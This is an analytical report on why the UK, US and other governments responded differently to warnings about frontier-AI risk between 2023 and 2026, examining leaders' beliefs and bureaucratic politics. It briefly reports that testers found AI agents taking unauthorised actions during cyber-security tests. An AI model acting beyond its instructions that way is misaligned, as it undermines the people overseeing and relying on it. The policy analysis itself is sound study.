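# How domestic politics shapes government responses to warnings about AI risk

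## Warnings about frontier AI and what counts as a government response

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies build them, nearly all American or Chinese. Since 2023, many of the scientists who developed the underlying methods and the heads of several of these companies have said that such models could do harm on a very large scale, through misuse or loss of human control. A frontier-risk warning is any such claim, public or private, by someone with relevant knowledge.

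Governments have received much the same warnings about AI but responded very differently. The European Union passed a binding law. The United Kingdom set up a testing institute but, as of December 2026, has no law on frontier AI. The US federal government imposed reporting duties in 2023, dropped them in 2025, and in 2026 combined voluntary testing with an abrupt use of export controls. China regulates AI services closely, though only partly to prevent catastrophe. Domestic politics may explain these differences, but the term covers several conflicting explanations, and testing them requires first agreeing on what counts as a warning and what counts as a response.

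### Who warns, and with what interest

The best-known warning is a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit whose mission is to reduce large-scale risks from AI. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that leading scientists and executives had signed it, and Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are the two most cited computer scientists, as well as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and some professors at Chinese universities, but nobody from Meta's leadership.

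A scientist who signs such a sentence risks some reputation and has little obvious to gain. Executives, by contrast, are warning about their own product. They may be sincerely alarmed, advertising how powerful the product is, or seeking rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier-AI rules, notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, which is consistent with all three motives, and a minister who hears such a warning cannot easily tell them apart.

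Other expert statements have asked for more. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) describe two from the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit. The first, in March 2023, called for a six-month pause in training the largest models and gathered over 30,000 signatures. The second, in October 2025, called for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Bengio signed both, as well as the one-sentence statement, so counting statements overstates the number of independent people giving warnings.

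Bengio also chairs the closest thing the field has to an official scientific assessment. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a regular review of the evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the second edition, with over 100 contributing experts and an advisory panel to which 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each named a member. The experts had full discretion over the content, but the British government commissioned the work and its secretariat sits inside the British testing institute, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. That arrangement gives the experts access to governments but may make the report less blunt. It makes no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*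 points out. It does describe an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

Companies also warn by disclosing what their models can do. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which reportedly could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across the major operating systems on its own. According to CSIS, concern about frontier safety within the Trump administration rose significantly afterwards. Such a disclosure is more informative than an open letter because it describes a specific ability of a specific model. But the company controls the evidence and the timing, and it benefits from appearing both powerful and careful. Anthropic has also published a transparency framework for legislators to adopt, so it is both warning governments and proposing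 how they should respond.

The last source is government itself. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests frontier models; the British one is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors warned the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day, and one of the MPs present published a transcript, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). In the central passage, the directors wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models, that there is evidence this speeds up development, and that how far it will go is highly uncertain. They also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that those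 methods will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). These institutes don't sell models, which helps their credibility, but they depend on ministers for money and on companies for access. CAISI, for example, tests models before release under agreements with five developers.

### How a warning becomes a measure, or doesn't

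A warning has an effect only if someone with power receives it, believes it, ranks it above other business and turns it into a measure. Political scientists know this best from warnings of war. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) reviews the literature on strategic surprise and gives examples of failure at different steps. The final warnings of a Japanese attack reached Pearl Harbor on the morning of 7 December 1941, when it may already have been too late to act on them. American leaders had signals about al-Qaida before September 2001, but they had built their security policy around missile defence. Israel's leaders received warning of the Yom Kippur War in 1973 but hesitated to mobilise, partly because mobilisation would hurt the economy.

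The case closest to frontier AI is American intelligence services' warning in early 2022 that Russia could invade Ukraine. The Biden administration accepted it in full, but the French and German governments remained unconvinced, largely because they remembered how wrong American intelligence had been about Iraq.

Ikani argues for grading warnings on the quality of their analysis, their passage through the organisation, and how receptive politicians are, rather than sorting them into successes and failures. Passage through the organisation is easy to overlook. A veto point is a stage of decision at which one actor, such as a legislative chamber or a president, can stop a measure. A warning from inside government meets veto points much earlier, in the offices it must pass through before any politician sees it.

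The largest comparative study of the problem, by Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), treats warnings as attempts at persuasion. *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* examines when a warning gets policymakers to pay attention, change their attitudes and mobilise. It covers three states, three international organisations and four conflicts, from Rwanda in 1994 to Ukraine in 2014. Their theoretical chapter, *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy*, separates three claims a warning may contain: a knowledge claim (this is likely to happen), a relevance claim (it matters to you) and an action claim (do this about it).

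The May 2023 statement makes a knowledge claim and a very strong relevance claim, but no action claim beyond "global priority". This vagueness is probably why so many people could sign it. This vagueness also lets a government present almost anything, from a speech to a statute, as its answer. The pause letter called for a precise action, which none of the four governments carried out.

Meyer and colleagues reach a conclusion that should make anyone careful about blaming politicians. In *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, they find that earlier research over-counted warnings, because many of the documents that later looked prophetic were hedged, opaque or buried in routine reporting. Meyer has said that the study challenges accounts that put the fault mainly on decision-makers' lack of will, in King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?*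 (2019). Six factors do most of the work in their explanation:

- how hard the case is to diagnose
- how much the government has at stake politically in the country concerned
- the ability and credibility of the warners inside government
- whether a small group of highly credible outsiders engages
- how crowded the agenda is
- which policies the government already favours

Most of these carry over to AI, but the diagnostic problem is worse. A warning of invasion is proved right or wrong within months. A warning that some future model might escape human control has no date attached, so a government can ignore it or act on it for years before it becomes clear whether that was the right choice. Insiders and outsiders are also harder to tell apart. Two days before his committee appearance, Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who are outside the state but know more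 about their unreleased models than any official does.

### A scale for the response

Uptake is what a government does because of a warning, not what it says about the warning. The scale below was created for this report and is not established in the literature, although Ikani's argument for grading by degree supports using a scale.

- **0, no response.** In February 2025, shortly after the first International AI Safety Report appeared, the US vice president JD Vance told the Paris summit "I'm not here to talk about AI safety", a line that Whittlestone quotes in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*.
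- **1, acknowledgement.** At Bletchley in November 2023 the governments present, China's among them, signed a declaration recognising that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm.
- **2, new state capacity.** Britain founded its AI Safety Institute the same month.
- **3, voluntary arrangement.** In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, 20 AI companies promised governments that they would write and follow safety frameworks.
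- **4, binding rule.** California's S.B. 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, obliges developers of frontier models to publish such frameworks.
- **5, binding rule enforced.** On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to block access by non-citizens to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

The June directive applied an old body of law to a new object, so it arguably did not enforce a frontier-AI rule, since none existed. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is harder to place. The California Attorney General's Office, in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. Scripps News, in *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), reports that the company is also accused of making deceptive safety claims. The suit is an attempt at enforcement,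 but it is still pending, and whether it belongs at step 5 depends on what the court does. It can also be unclear whether warnings caused a response. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before any of the warnings described above, so only the later provisions on general-purpose models can plausibly count as uptake.

The uptake scale records only action, so a high step does not necessarily mean a good response. Ikani would count a warning as politically successful if leaders considered it properly and dismissed it on its merits, but the same episode would score only 0 or 1 on the uptake scale.

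Durability is one of two other things that need separate judgement. The June directive reached the top of the scale, but the two models were back on 1 July. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 lasted fifteen months. Britain's institute, rated only 2, has outlasted the government that founded it. The order of the three by lasting effect is roughly the reverse of their order on the scale.

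The other is fit, meaning whether the measure addresses the danger in the warning. Blocking foreigners from a model that finds software flaws addresses some of the threat from foreign hackers, but not the threat from American ones or the risk of losing control of AI. Burnham's response to the AISI letter has a similar gap. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced a Cabinet committee on AI and a plan for an international compact, and promised to pass a cyber-security bill. The bill covers essential services, data centres and IT providers, while the letter was about AI systems that build other AI systems.

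### The main decisions, 2023 to 2026

CSIS documents most of the American and European measures up to June 2026. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) covers the draft order of May 2026 and the White House pact of September 2026.

| Date | Government | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | US | White House obtains voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies |
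| July 2023 | China | Regulators issue interim measures on generative AI services |
| October 2023 | US | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI safety |
| November 2023 | UK | Government hosts the Bletchley summit and founds the AI Safety Institute |
| May 2024 | UK | Government co-hosts the Seoul summit, where companies sign safety commitments |
| June 2024 | EU | EU enacts the AI Act |
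| September 2024 | US (California) | Governor vetoes S.B. 1047 |
| September 2024 | China | Standards committee publishes a voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework |
| January 2025 | US | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| February 2025 | UK | Government renames its institute the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | US | Commerce Department renames its institute CAISI |
| July 2025 | US | White House releases the AI Action Plan |
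| July 2025 | EU | Commission publishes the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI |
| September 2025 | US (California) | Governor signs S.B. 53 |
| December 2025 | US | President orders a task force to challenge state AI laws |
| December 2025 | US (New York) | Governor signs the RAISE Act |
| January 2026 | China | Amended Cybersecurity Law, with an article on AI, takes effect |
| March 2026 | US | White House asks Congress to override state AI laws |
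| May 2026 | US | White House drops a draft order for 90-day federal testing |
| June 2026 | US | President signs an order for voluntary pre-release access |
| June 2026 | US | Government blocks non-citizens' access to Mythos and Fable |
| September 2026 | US | Six AI companies sign a voluntary safety pact at the White House |
| November 2026 | US (California) | Attorney general sues OpenAI |
| November 2026 | UK | Prime minister creates an AI Cabinet committee |

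### Six explanations

If leaders' beliefs determine how a government responds to warnings, a change of leader should change the response even where the institutions and the warnings stay the same, and a leader who believes the warnings should act without much outside pressure.

If agencies and advisers decide the response, the measure is likely to fit the work of whichever agency won the argument. A science ministry might set up a testing programme, for example, and a trade department might ban exports. Political scientists call this explanation bureaucratic politics. It treats policy as a bargain between officials whose positions reflect their agencies' interests.

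The industry explanation attributes government responses partly to lobbying and partly to structural power, the influence a firm has because governments depend on its investment, technology or expertise. If this explanation is right, government measures should go only about as far as the leading companies will accept. CSIS finds that the most burdensome American state bills failed, while modest ones close to existing company practice became law. This pattern is consistent with industry influence, but cautious legislatures could also have produced it.

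If legislative institutions determine how governments respond to warnings, binding rules should appear where there are few veto points, or where a suitable bill was already moving through the legislature when the warnings came.

The most important thing to track among voters is salience, which is how much weight they give an issue compared with others, as distinct from what they think about it. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans said superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe, but a politician can infer very little from this about whether anyone will vote on the issue. If voters drive government responses, we should expect governments to act when salience rises, especially near elections, and majorities like this one to have little effect until then.

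In the remaining explanation, the cause lies outside domestic politics. A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that moves a problem up the agenda. It should prompt several countries to respond at about the same time, whoever governs them. It may do this by opening a policy window, a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide. Whittlestone's advice to draft regulation before it is politically possible depends on such windows opening. A foreign rival close behind in AI should instead make every government slower to restrain its own companies.

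These predictions overlap. Whittlestone offers three possible reasons why political interest in AI safety fell between the Bletchley and Paris summits: changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of international competition. Each reason fits a different explanation, and all three changes happened within the same fifteen months.

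## The view that leaders' beliefs decide

Britain and the United States both changed leaders between the Bletchley and Paris summits, and both governments' interest in catastrophic risk fell at about the same time. The simplest explanation is that Rishi Sunak and Joe Biden believed the warnings and their successors didn't.

On this view, leaders' beliefs matter because a prime minister or president can follow only a few subjects closely. Most subjects that reach them have some pressure behind them, such as a department that wants money or an angry public. In 2023 frontier risk had very little behind it except the warnings. The evidence couldn't settle the matter for a leader either, since scientists disagreed about it, nobody could say when the harm would come, and the people who knew most about the models were selling them. Leaders therefore rely on what they already think and on what two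 or three trusted people tell them. If they think the danger is real, they spend time on it and officials start work; otherwise it waits, and hardly anyone outside government notices.

### What research on leaders supports

Historians have long written as if individuals matter. Byman and Pollack (2001), in *Let Us Now Praise Great Men*, use the example of the Seven Years' War. Prussia was near collapse when the Russian empress Elizabeth died and her successor, who admired the Prussian king, made peace. The armies and the Russian state were the same as before, and only the ruler had changed. Political scientists have been more reluctant to build on such cases, because a theory in which everything depends on one person's opinions predicts very little.

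Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, did a lot to change that. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), he argued that explaining what states do requires knowing what their decision-makers believe. Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo, whom he mentored, set out his reasons in the roundtable that opens with Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*. People facing the same danger disagree about it. Churchill warned about Germany soon after Hitler took power, while Chamberlain reached similar conclusions only in March 1939. Domestic institutions explain continuity in a country's policy better than they explain change, which often comes when one leader replaces another. Jervis also described habits of mind that make warnings hard to absorb. People interpret new evidence through whatever is already on their minds, and they fiercely resist changing their attitudes.

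Later in his career, Jervis argued the other side. He reviewed the American presidents since the end of the Cold War and concluded that we cannot clearly infer that their differences explain much of US foreign policy. Casler and Yarhi-Milo note that he saw serious limits in even well-constructed comparisons of leaders.

Elizabeth Saunders's *Transformative Choices* (2009) compares how John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson handled Vietnam. Both were Democrats governing through the same institutions during the Cold War. Kennedy thought a weak state's internal order was itself a source of danger, so his strategy interfered deeply in South Vietnam's institutions. Johnson saw the danger in aggression from the North and concentrated on defeating it.

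Her method is useful well beyond Vietnam. She uses evidence from before each man took office to establish what he believed, so she does not infer the belief from the decision it is supposed to explain. She also looks for "policy investments", meaning the staff, budgets, new bodies and contingency plans through which a leader prepares for one sort of threat over another. Outsiders can observe these before a crisis, and they may make it hard for the leader to change course quickly.

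Some of her reviewers wanted to limit the claim. In a roundtable on her later book (Logevall, MacDonald and colleagues, 2012, *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 8*), Paul MacDonald argues that beliefs shape the form of an intervention more than whether it happens, which depends more on the size of the crisis and on what is feasible. He also thinks that leaders act on several overlapping beliefs at once, including beliefs about what their own country can achieve. He points out that Johnson faced a much worse war in 1965 than Kennedy had, so the change of strategy may have had as much to do with the state of the war as with the change of president.

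Sending troops is also an imperfect model for AI policy. A president can send troops largely on personal authority but cannot pass a statute that way. If leaders' beliefs matter for AI, they should matter most for appointments, budgets, summits and decrees, which a leader can order directly.

### Sunak's conversion in 2023

Sunak became prime minister in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He was a former finance minister with a Stanford business degree and an obvious liking for technology companies, but no record of worrying about AI catastrophe. In February 2023 he created a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On 29 March the department published a white paper on AI regulation that promised a "pro-innovation approach", left AI to existing regulators and mentioned existential risk only in passing. In April the government announced an initial £100 million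 for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. At first the taskforce was mainly meant to give Britain some capability of its own and to encourage safe adoption.

The change came within weeks. On 24 May Sunak and his technology secretary met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement with the three executives, listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. According to Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges 'Existential' Risk Of AI*, Sunak had never publicly acknowledged such a threat before. The meeting took place six days before the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, so he wasn't reacting to it. The companies also agreed to work closely with the taskforce.

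In June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety, and the government appointed Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had argued in the *Financial Times* that spring for slowing down the race to "God-like AI". By September the taskforce was now called the Frontier AI Taskforce and was concentrating on risk. At the close of the Bletchley summit, held on 1 and 2 November, Sunak made the taskforce permanent as an institute for testing new types of AI, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

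These steps closely match Saunders's list of policy investments: a budget, a staff, a new body and someone in charge who shared the leader's concern. Much of the money was already available before Sunak said anything about existential risk, but its purpose changed. Other explanations fit this episode poorly, because no British election was decided by AI risk, no other country had an institute to copy, and nothing had gone badly wrong. Britain in 2023 is probably the best evidence for the view that leaders' beliefs decide how governments respond.

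But Sunak's case fits Saunders's theory less well than it first seems to. She expects leaders to form their causal beliefs before they take office and rarely to change them. Sunak seems to have acquired his in office, over about two months in which OpenAI released GPT-4, thousands of people signed the pause letter and three chief executives came to Downing Street. So his belief may be only an intermediate cause, itself produced by the technology and by the people who got to see him. He also had political reasons to take up the subject. His party was far behind in the polls, and Britain, outside the EU, was looking for something to lead on. None of this shows that he was insincere, but it makes it hard to tell how far he acted from belief and how far from political interest.

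It is harder for this view to explain why Sunak produced no law. He gave his reasons in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak 2023), delivered on 26 October 2023, a week before the summit. He began by saying that the easy speech, "the one in my heart I really want to give", would be about AI's opportunities. He then went through the dangers, including terrorists using AI to make biological weapons and humanity losing control of AI altogether, the second of which he treated as unlikely but extreme. He said that companies shouldn't be left to judge the safety of their own AI, but that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", partly on the principle of encouraging innovation and partly because governments couldn't write sensible laws for something they didn't yet understand.

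Parliament would very likely have passed a short bill on frontier models if Rishi Sunak had proposed one, since the Conservatives had won a majority of 80 in 2019 and still had a comfortable one. In February 2024 his government accepted that every country would eventually need legislation, once the risks were better understood, but it went no further.

MacDonald's point about overlapping beliefs best explains Sunak's response. Sunak acted because he believed that the danger might be real, but he also believed that early regulation does harm, so he set up an institute to study models instead of introducing licensing.

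The choice had lasting consequences, which MPs described three years later in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They praised the institute's work but pointed out that it isn't a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that anything will happen when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

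### Starmer and the bill that never came

Keir Starmer replaced Sunak as prime minister after Labour defeated the Conservatives in the general election of 4 July 2024. Most of the factors behind the other explanations stayed the same, including the parliamentary system, the department, the institute and the leading companies. Labour had also promised to go further than Sunak. Its manifesto, quoted in Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, committed the party to "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".

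On paper, few promises in British politics would have been easier to keep. Labour had a majority of more than 170, and by convention the House of Lords doesn't block bills that carry out a manifesto. Yet the government began to retreat within two weeks of the election. In the King's Speech of 17 July, in which the monarch reads out the government's legislative plans, it said only that it would seek to establish "the appropriate legislation" for the most powerful models, and its list of bills didn't include one on AI. An article in ThePrint quoted Nathan Benaich, an AI investor, as saying that the companies would be "collectively breathing a sigh of relief".

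Ministers kept saying that the bill was coming. On 26 July 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that the government remained committed to AI legislation. More than a year later, PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill to be further delayed* (2025) cited that statement in criticising the government. In November 2024 he said that a law would come within the next year. It would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and make the institute independent of ministers.

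By then Starmer's attention was on growth. On the day in July that Kyle promised legislation, he also commissioned Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, to write a plan for using AI to expand the economy. Starmer launched the plan in January 2025 and, as Pinsent Masons' *UK AI action plan provides for shift in regulatory approach* reports, endorsed all 50 of its recommendations. One was that Britain should consider more central control of AI regulation if existing regulators did too little to promote innovation. Starmer said at the launch that Britain would test and understand AI before regulating it, which is nearly what Sunak had said fifteen months earlier. The government renamed the institute in February.

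The bill then stalled as ministers widened it. Chambers' *UK AI Bill loading*, a guide for company lawyers, describes how they put off a quick, focused bill in favour of wider and more complex legislation, which they might introduce as early as May 2026. The wider bill was also supposed to deal with copyright, over which the government was already fighting musicians and publishers, so a fairly simple measure about a handful of companies had to wait for a very difficult one. In September 2025 Liz Kendall replaced Kyle. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill, and the narrow bill had lapsed without the public ever seeing a draft. Figueiredo's *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* (2026) reports that the speech did include a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let companies try out AI tools with fewer safeguards under controlled conditions.

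This fits fairly well with the view that leaders' beliefs decide. The promise was the party's, and there's little sign that Starmer personally cared about it. Scott Bade of the consultancy Eurasia Group predicted the result at the start. In GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer*, he doubted that Starmer would make AI a signature issue and expected Britain to keep showing up in international discussions, with its ambitions "dialed down a peg or two". Clifford's career also supports the view. He helped prepare the Bletchley summit as Sunak's representative, then wrote a growth plan for Starmer. Because the same adviser did quite different work for each prime minister, it seems that the prime ministers were setting the task.

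Nobody has good independent evidence of what Starmer believed about frontier risk. If the only sign of his indifference is that he didn't pass the bill, the argument has the circularity that Saunders designed her method to avoid. There are also other explanations for the delay. In TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls*, campaigners said that American resistance to strong rules was quietly shaping British policy, while officials said that Britain already regulated AI and shouldn't hinder innovation. Waiting was also more defensible in 2024 than it looks now. Ritchie supports regulation but concedes that the case for it then depended heavily on what future systems might do.

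That excuse was weaker by the summer of 2026. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the institute had documented agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that took unauthorised actions during cyber-security tests, though it found no harm outside the tests. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the voluntary system in August without ruling out a law. He said in ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns* that his priority was public safety rather than "obsessing only with the mechanism". He also called Britain's access to models before release "really, really unique", shared only with the United States. A minister who values that access has a reason to avoid a fight with the companies that grant it, whatever he or the prime minister believes about the risk.

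### Biden's order and its revocation

Biden's personal interest in AI also grew quickly during 2023. On 4 May he dropped in on a White House meeting between Vice President Kamala Harris and the heads of four AI companies, and told them that their work had enormous potential and enormous danger. In June he met outside experts in San Francisco. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who coordinated AI policy, later told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake images of himself and learned about voice cloning. Reed also said that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain at Camp David, and that it had given him more to worry about. The anecdote deserves some scepticism, because Reed was promoting a new policy and had good reason to portray the president as engaged. The film came out in July, after both meetings, so it can at most have strengthened a concern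 Biden already had.

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its provisions on frontier models relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents wide powers over industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, probably more than any existing model had used, had to report its training plans and safety test results to the government. It also had to report how it protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy it). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters. The order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write testing guidelines, but it gave no official the power to stop a model's release.

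The duty to report was binding, so the order reached step 4 on the uptake scale. Sunak never got that far, although he talked more about extinction than Biden did and had a parliamentary majority. If the strength of a leader's belief decided the outcome, Sunak should have gone further than Biden. Biden went further partly because he already had a statute that officials could stretch to cover AI reporting, and partly because his party was comfortable with regulating companies and Sunak's wasn't.

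The rest of the order also reflected the influence of Biden's party. Most of the text dealt with discrimination, workers' rights, privacy, skilled immigration and the government's own use of AI, which mattered to civil-rights groups and trade unions in the Democratic coalition. Biden's staff had been working on some of these subjects before ChatGPT existed, and published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. His alarm in 2023 probably sped up this work and led to the frontier provisions, but the order would have looked very different if it had responded only to the warnings.

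That breadth made the order an easier target. Donald Trump promised in December 2023 to cancel it, and the Republican platform of July 2024 pledged to repeal it on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office, along with dozens of Biden's other measures. This ended the reporting duties for frontier models, and there's no sign that anyone in the new administration considered them separately. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the reporting regular but hadn't finished it.

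Trump's revocation of Biden's order is weaker support for the view than it first appears. The leader changed, the institutions stayed the same and the policy reversed in a day, but Trump doesn't seem to have thought that AI was safe. In a television interview in February 2024, after promising to cancel the order but before doing so, he called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there". The revocation is easier to explain by what his party and donors thought of the order than by what Trump thought of the risk.

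### Whether the beliefs are causes

Sceptics can say that in each of these cases the leader's belief was the last step in a process that other people had mostly settled. Saunders (2021) makes this objection more precise in *Elites in the Making and Breaking of Foreign Policy*, although her earlier work did much to revive the study of leaders. She argues that scholars need to study how people reach powerful positions, what incentives they face there, and how they deal with other elites and the public. The same person may behave quite differently in different roles, and powerful people often fail to get what they strongly want.

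Jonathan Berry is a good British example. He was AI minister in Sunak's government, which declined to legislate. Since leaving office, he has argued that the law should explicitly regulate systems that pose existential risks, TechRepublic reports. He may have changed his mind as the models improved. But it is also much easier for an opposition peer to call for a law than for a minister to introduce one.

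Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that party explains Sunak's summit badly, although it explains Trump's revocation well. Nothing in the Conservative programme pointed towards a summit on losing control of AI, and a different Conservative prime minister might well have left the subject to the regulators named in the white paper. Defenders can also say that leaders choose whom to listen to, and that Sunak could have picked someone other than Hogarth. This reply is weaker, because a leader with no settled view may not know what he is choosing when he picks an adviser.

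Defenders of this view explain the missing statutes by saying that the view was only ever about attention. They say a leader who believes a warning will put people and money to work on it, but the kind of measure that results depends on other things, including the leader's other beliefs. This seems right, but it concedes a lot, because most of the disagreement between governments is about whether to bind companies, and belief in the danger has predicted very little about that. It also lets defenders rescue the theory whenever it fails by finding another belief that explains the result. This is mostly not a problem in Sunak's case, because he stated both of his beliefs publicly before he founded the institute, and his dislike of regulation was older than his interest in AI. It is a problem in Starmer's case, which shouldn't count as evidence for either side until memoirs or official papers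 show what he thought.

Leaders can also use their own authority to undo what their predecessors ordered on theirs. The next president ended Biden's reporting duties on his first day in office. Starmer kept Sunak's department, but Andy Burnham scrapped it within days of becoming prime minister in mid-2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*. The institute survived both changes of prime minister. It had staff and relationships with the companies that a successor would want to keep, and because it relied on the companies' voluntary cooperation, keeping it did not require imposing anything on them.

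A fairer test than any of these would keep the party constant while the leader changed, as Saunders did with Kennedy and Johnson. The handover from Starmer to Burnham comes closest, with the same party, the same majority and the same unkept promise. By the end of November Burnham was telling MPs to see the day as "the start of a new conversation about AI", in the exchange Byrne transcribed. Starmer had said nothing like it, but he had also never received a letter like the one Burnham read out that day, and the institute's reports of agents exceeding their instructions had come only in the preceding months. The circumstances had changed along with the leader, as they had in Vietnam between Kennedy and Johnson.

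## The view that agencies and advisers decide

Between April and August 2026, US policy on frontier AI changed direction several times, although the president, the governing party and Congress stayed the same. The White House drafted an order on testing new models, cancelled the signing, and issued nearly the same text twelve days later. Ten days after that, the Commerce Department forced two of the most capable models in the world off the market, then let them back within three weeks. These changes may have come from a contest among the people who worked for the president, since his own beliefs are unlikely to have changed so often.

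### Bureaucratic politics as a theory

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, set out the theory of bureaucratic politics in *Essence of Decision* (1971), his book on the Cuban missile crisis. Morton Halperin, who had worked in the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff, developed it in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974). Both men objected to writing "the United States decided" as though a government were one person choosing the best means to an end.

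On this view, each official tends to notice the side of a problem that his own agency deals with. Told that a computer program can break into almost any system, a finance minister thinks of banks and a general thinks of enemy hackers. They then argue about what to do and who will be in charge, because whoever runs a programme gets its staff and makes the later decisions. Allison called the regular routes to a decision "action channels", which determine who takes part and whose signature a measure needs. Officials bargain within these channels with unequal influence, which can come from legal powers, expertise or access to the president. The result is often something that none of them would have chosen alone, and the agency that carries it out relies on its existing procedures.

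Halperin's study of missile defence shows that the results can be odd. In 1967 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a large system to stop Soviet missiles, but the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, opposed building any system. President Johnson wanted to avoid an open break with either side. McNamara eventually announced a small system to defend against China, in a speech that mostly argued against missile defence.

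If governments work like this, we should expect agencies to respond to the parts of a general warning about AI that match their jobs. Parts that match no agency's job, such as loss of control over a future system, would get little response. Officials would argue over who tests models at least as much as over whether anyone should, and the winning agency's usual tools would shape the resulting policy even where they suit the danger badly.

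### How Mythos reached the government

Anthropic announced Mythos in early April 2026. It gave access to only about 40 organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. Senior officials were already worried. About a week earlier, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had asked leading technology executives how secure their models were and how to respond to cyber attacks, according to a CNBC report cited in *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (Varghese, 2026). Vance had dismissed AI safety at the Paris summit, but TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reports that he became concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos.

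Bessent's response was close to a textbook case of an official seeing the part of a problem that his agency is responsible for. On 7 April he and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street leaders to the Treasury to make sure they were protecting their systems. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) relied on anonymous sources for this, but Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, confirmed the meeting on television, as Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports. On 27 April the Treasury held a round table on cyber-security with banks, insurers and regulators. The U.S. Treasury's press release, *AI Innovation Series* (2026), says the series is meant to support the strength and resilience of the financial system.

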